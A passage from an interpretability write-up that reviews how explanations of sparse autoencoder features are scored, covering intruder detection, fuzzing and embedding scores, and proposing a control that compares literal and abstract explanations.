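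In Paulo and Belrose's main test, intruder detection, the judge sees five texts and has to pick the one that doesn't activate a feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range and have their active tokens highlighted, while the intruder has random tokens highlighted. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs on a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and averaged 64% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

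Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The agreement is encouraging, but the people who designed the test also supplied the human answers.

They also checked which other scores agreed with the human results. The example embedding score compares texts using a small embedding model, which in this case they had fine-tuned for a similar task.

| Score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
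|---|---|
| Example embedding, no explanation | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing, with an explanation | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection, with an explanation | 0.48 |

Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing the least reliable score when explanations are reworded, but it does well here, possibly because fuzzing and intruder detection both show highlighted tokens, whereas detection hides them. A feature that fires on one obvious word is easy in both tasks because the judge sees the same word highlighted repeatedly. The agreement between fuzzing and intruder detection may therefore partly reflect how visible a feature's trigger is. The highlighting could also contain a shortcut of the kind Chen found, since the intruder gets a fixed number of highlights in random places, but Chen did not audit this test.

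Like detection with random negatives, intruder detection doesn't show whether a feature follows a word or an idea. If all four activating texts contain "refund", a harder version could use "The crossword answer was refund" as the intruder, as long as it doesn't activate the feature. A judge could then find the intruder by recognising the idea the other four texts share, but not by looking for the word, since all five contain it.

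Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four texts had strong activations and the intruder had a weak one, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. In the reverse case it succeeded only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing, perhaps because the one clear example looked the most typical of the five. The 51% success rate suggests that strong and weak examples often differ visibly, as they would if the strongest all contained "refund" and the weaker ones expressed the idea in other words. The weak examples could equally be noise.

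### A control for the level of an explanation

None of these audits compares a literal explanation of a feature with an abstract one, but a small change to Chen's shuffled control would allow that comparison. Researchers would write two explanations for each feature, such as "the word 'refund'" and "getting money back", and score both on the same items. If the two scored nearly the same for most features, the items could not distinguish form from meaning, even if both explanations scored far above a shuffled one. Items that use random texts as negatives, as most pipelines do, would probably fail this check.

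Researchers could then use random networks to check whether a test gives the correct version of an explanation the higher score. For single-token features of a fully random network, the literal version is correct, so a good test should score it higher. For features of a trained model that pass a matched reword test, the abstract version should score higher. Repeating the comparison with several draws of examples and several wordings of each version would show whether the result is stable enough to trust for a single feature.
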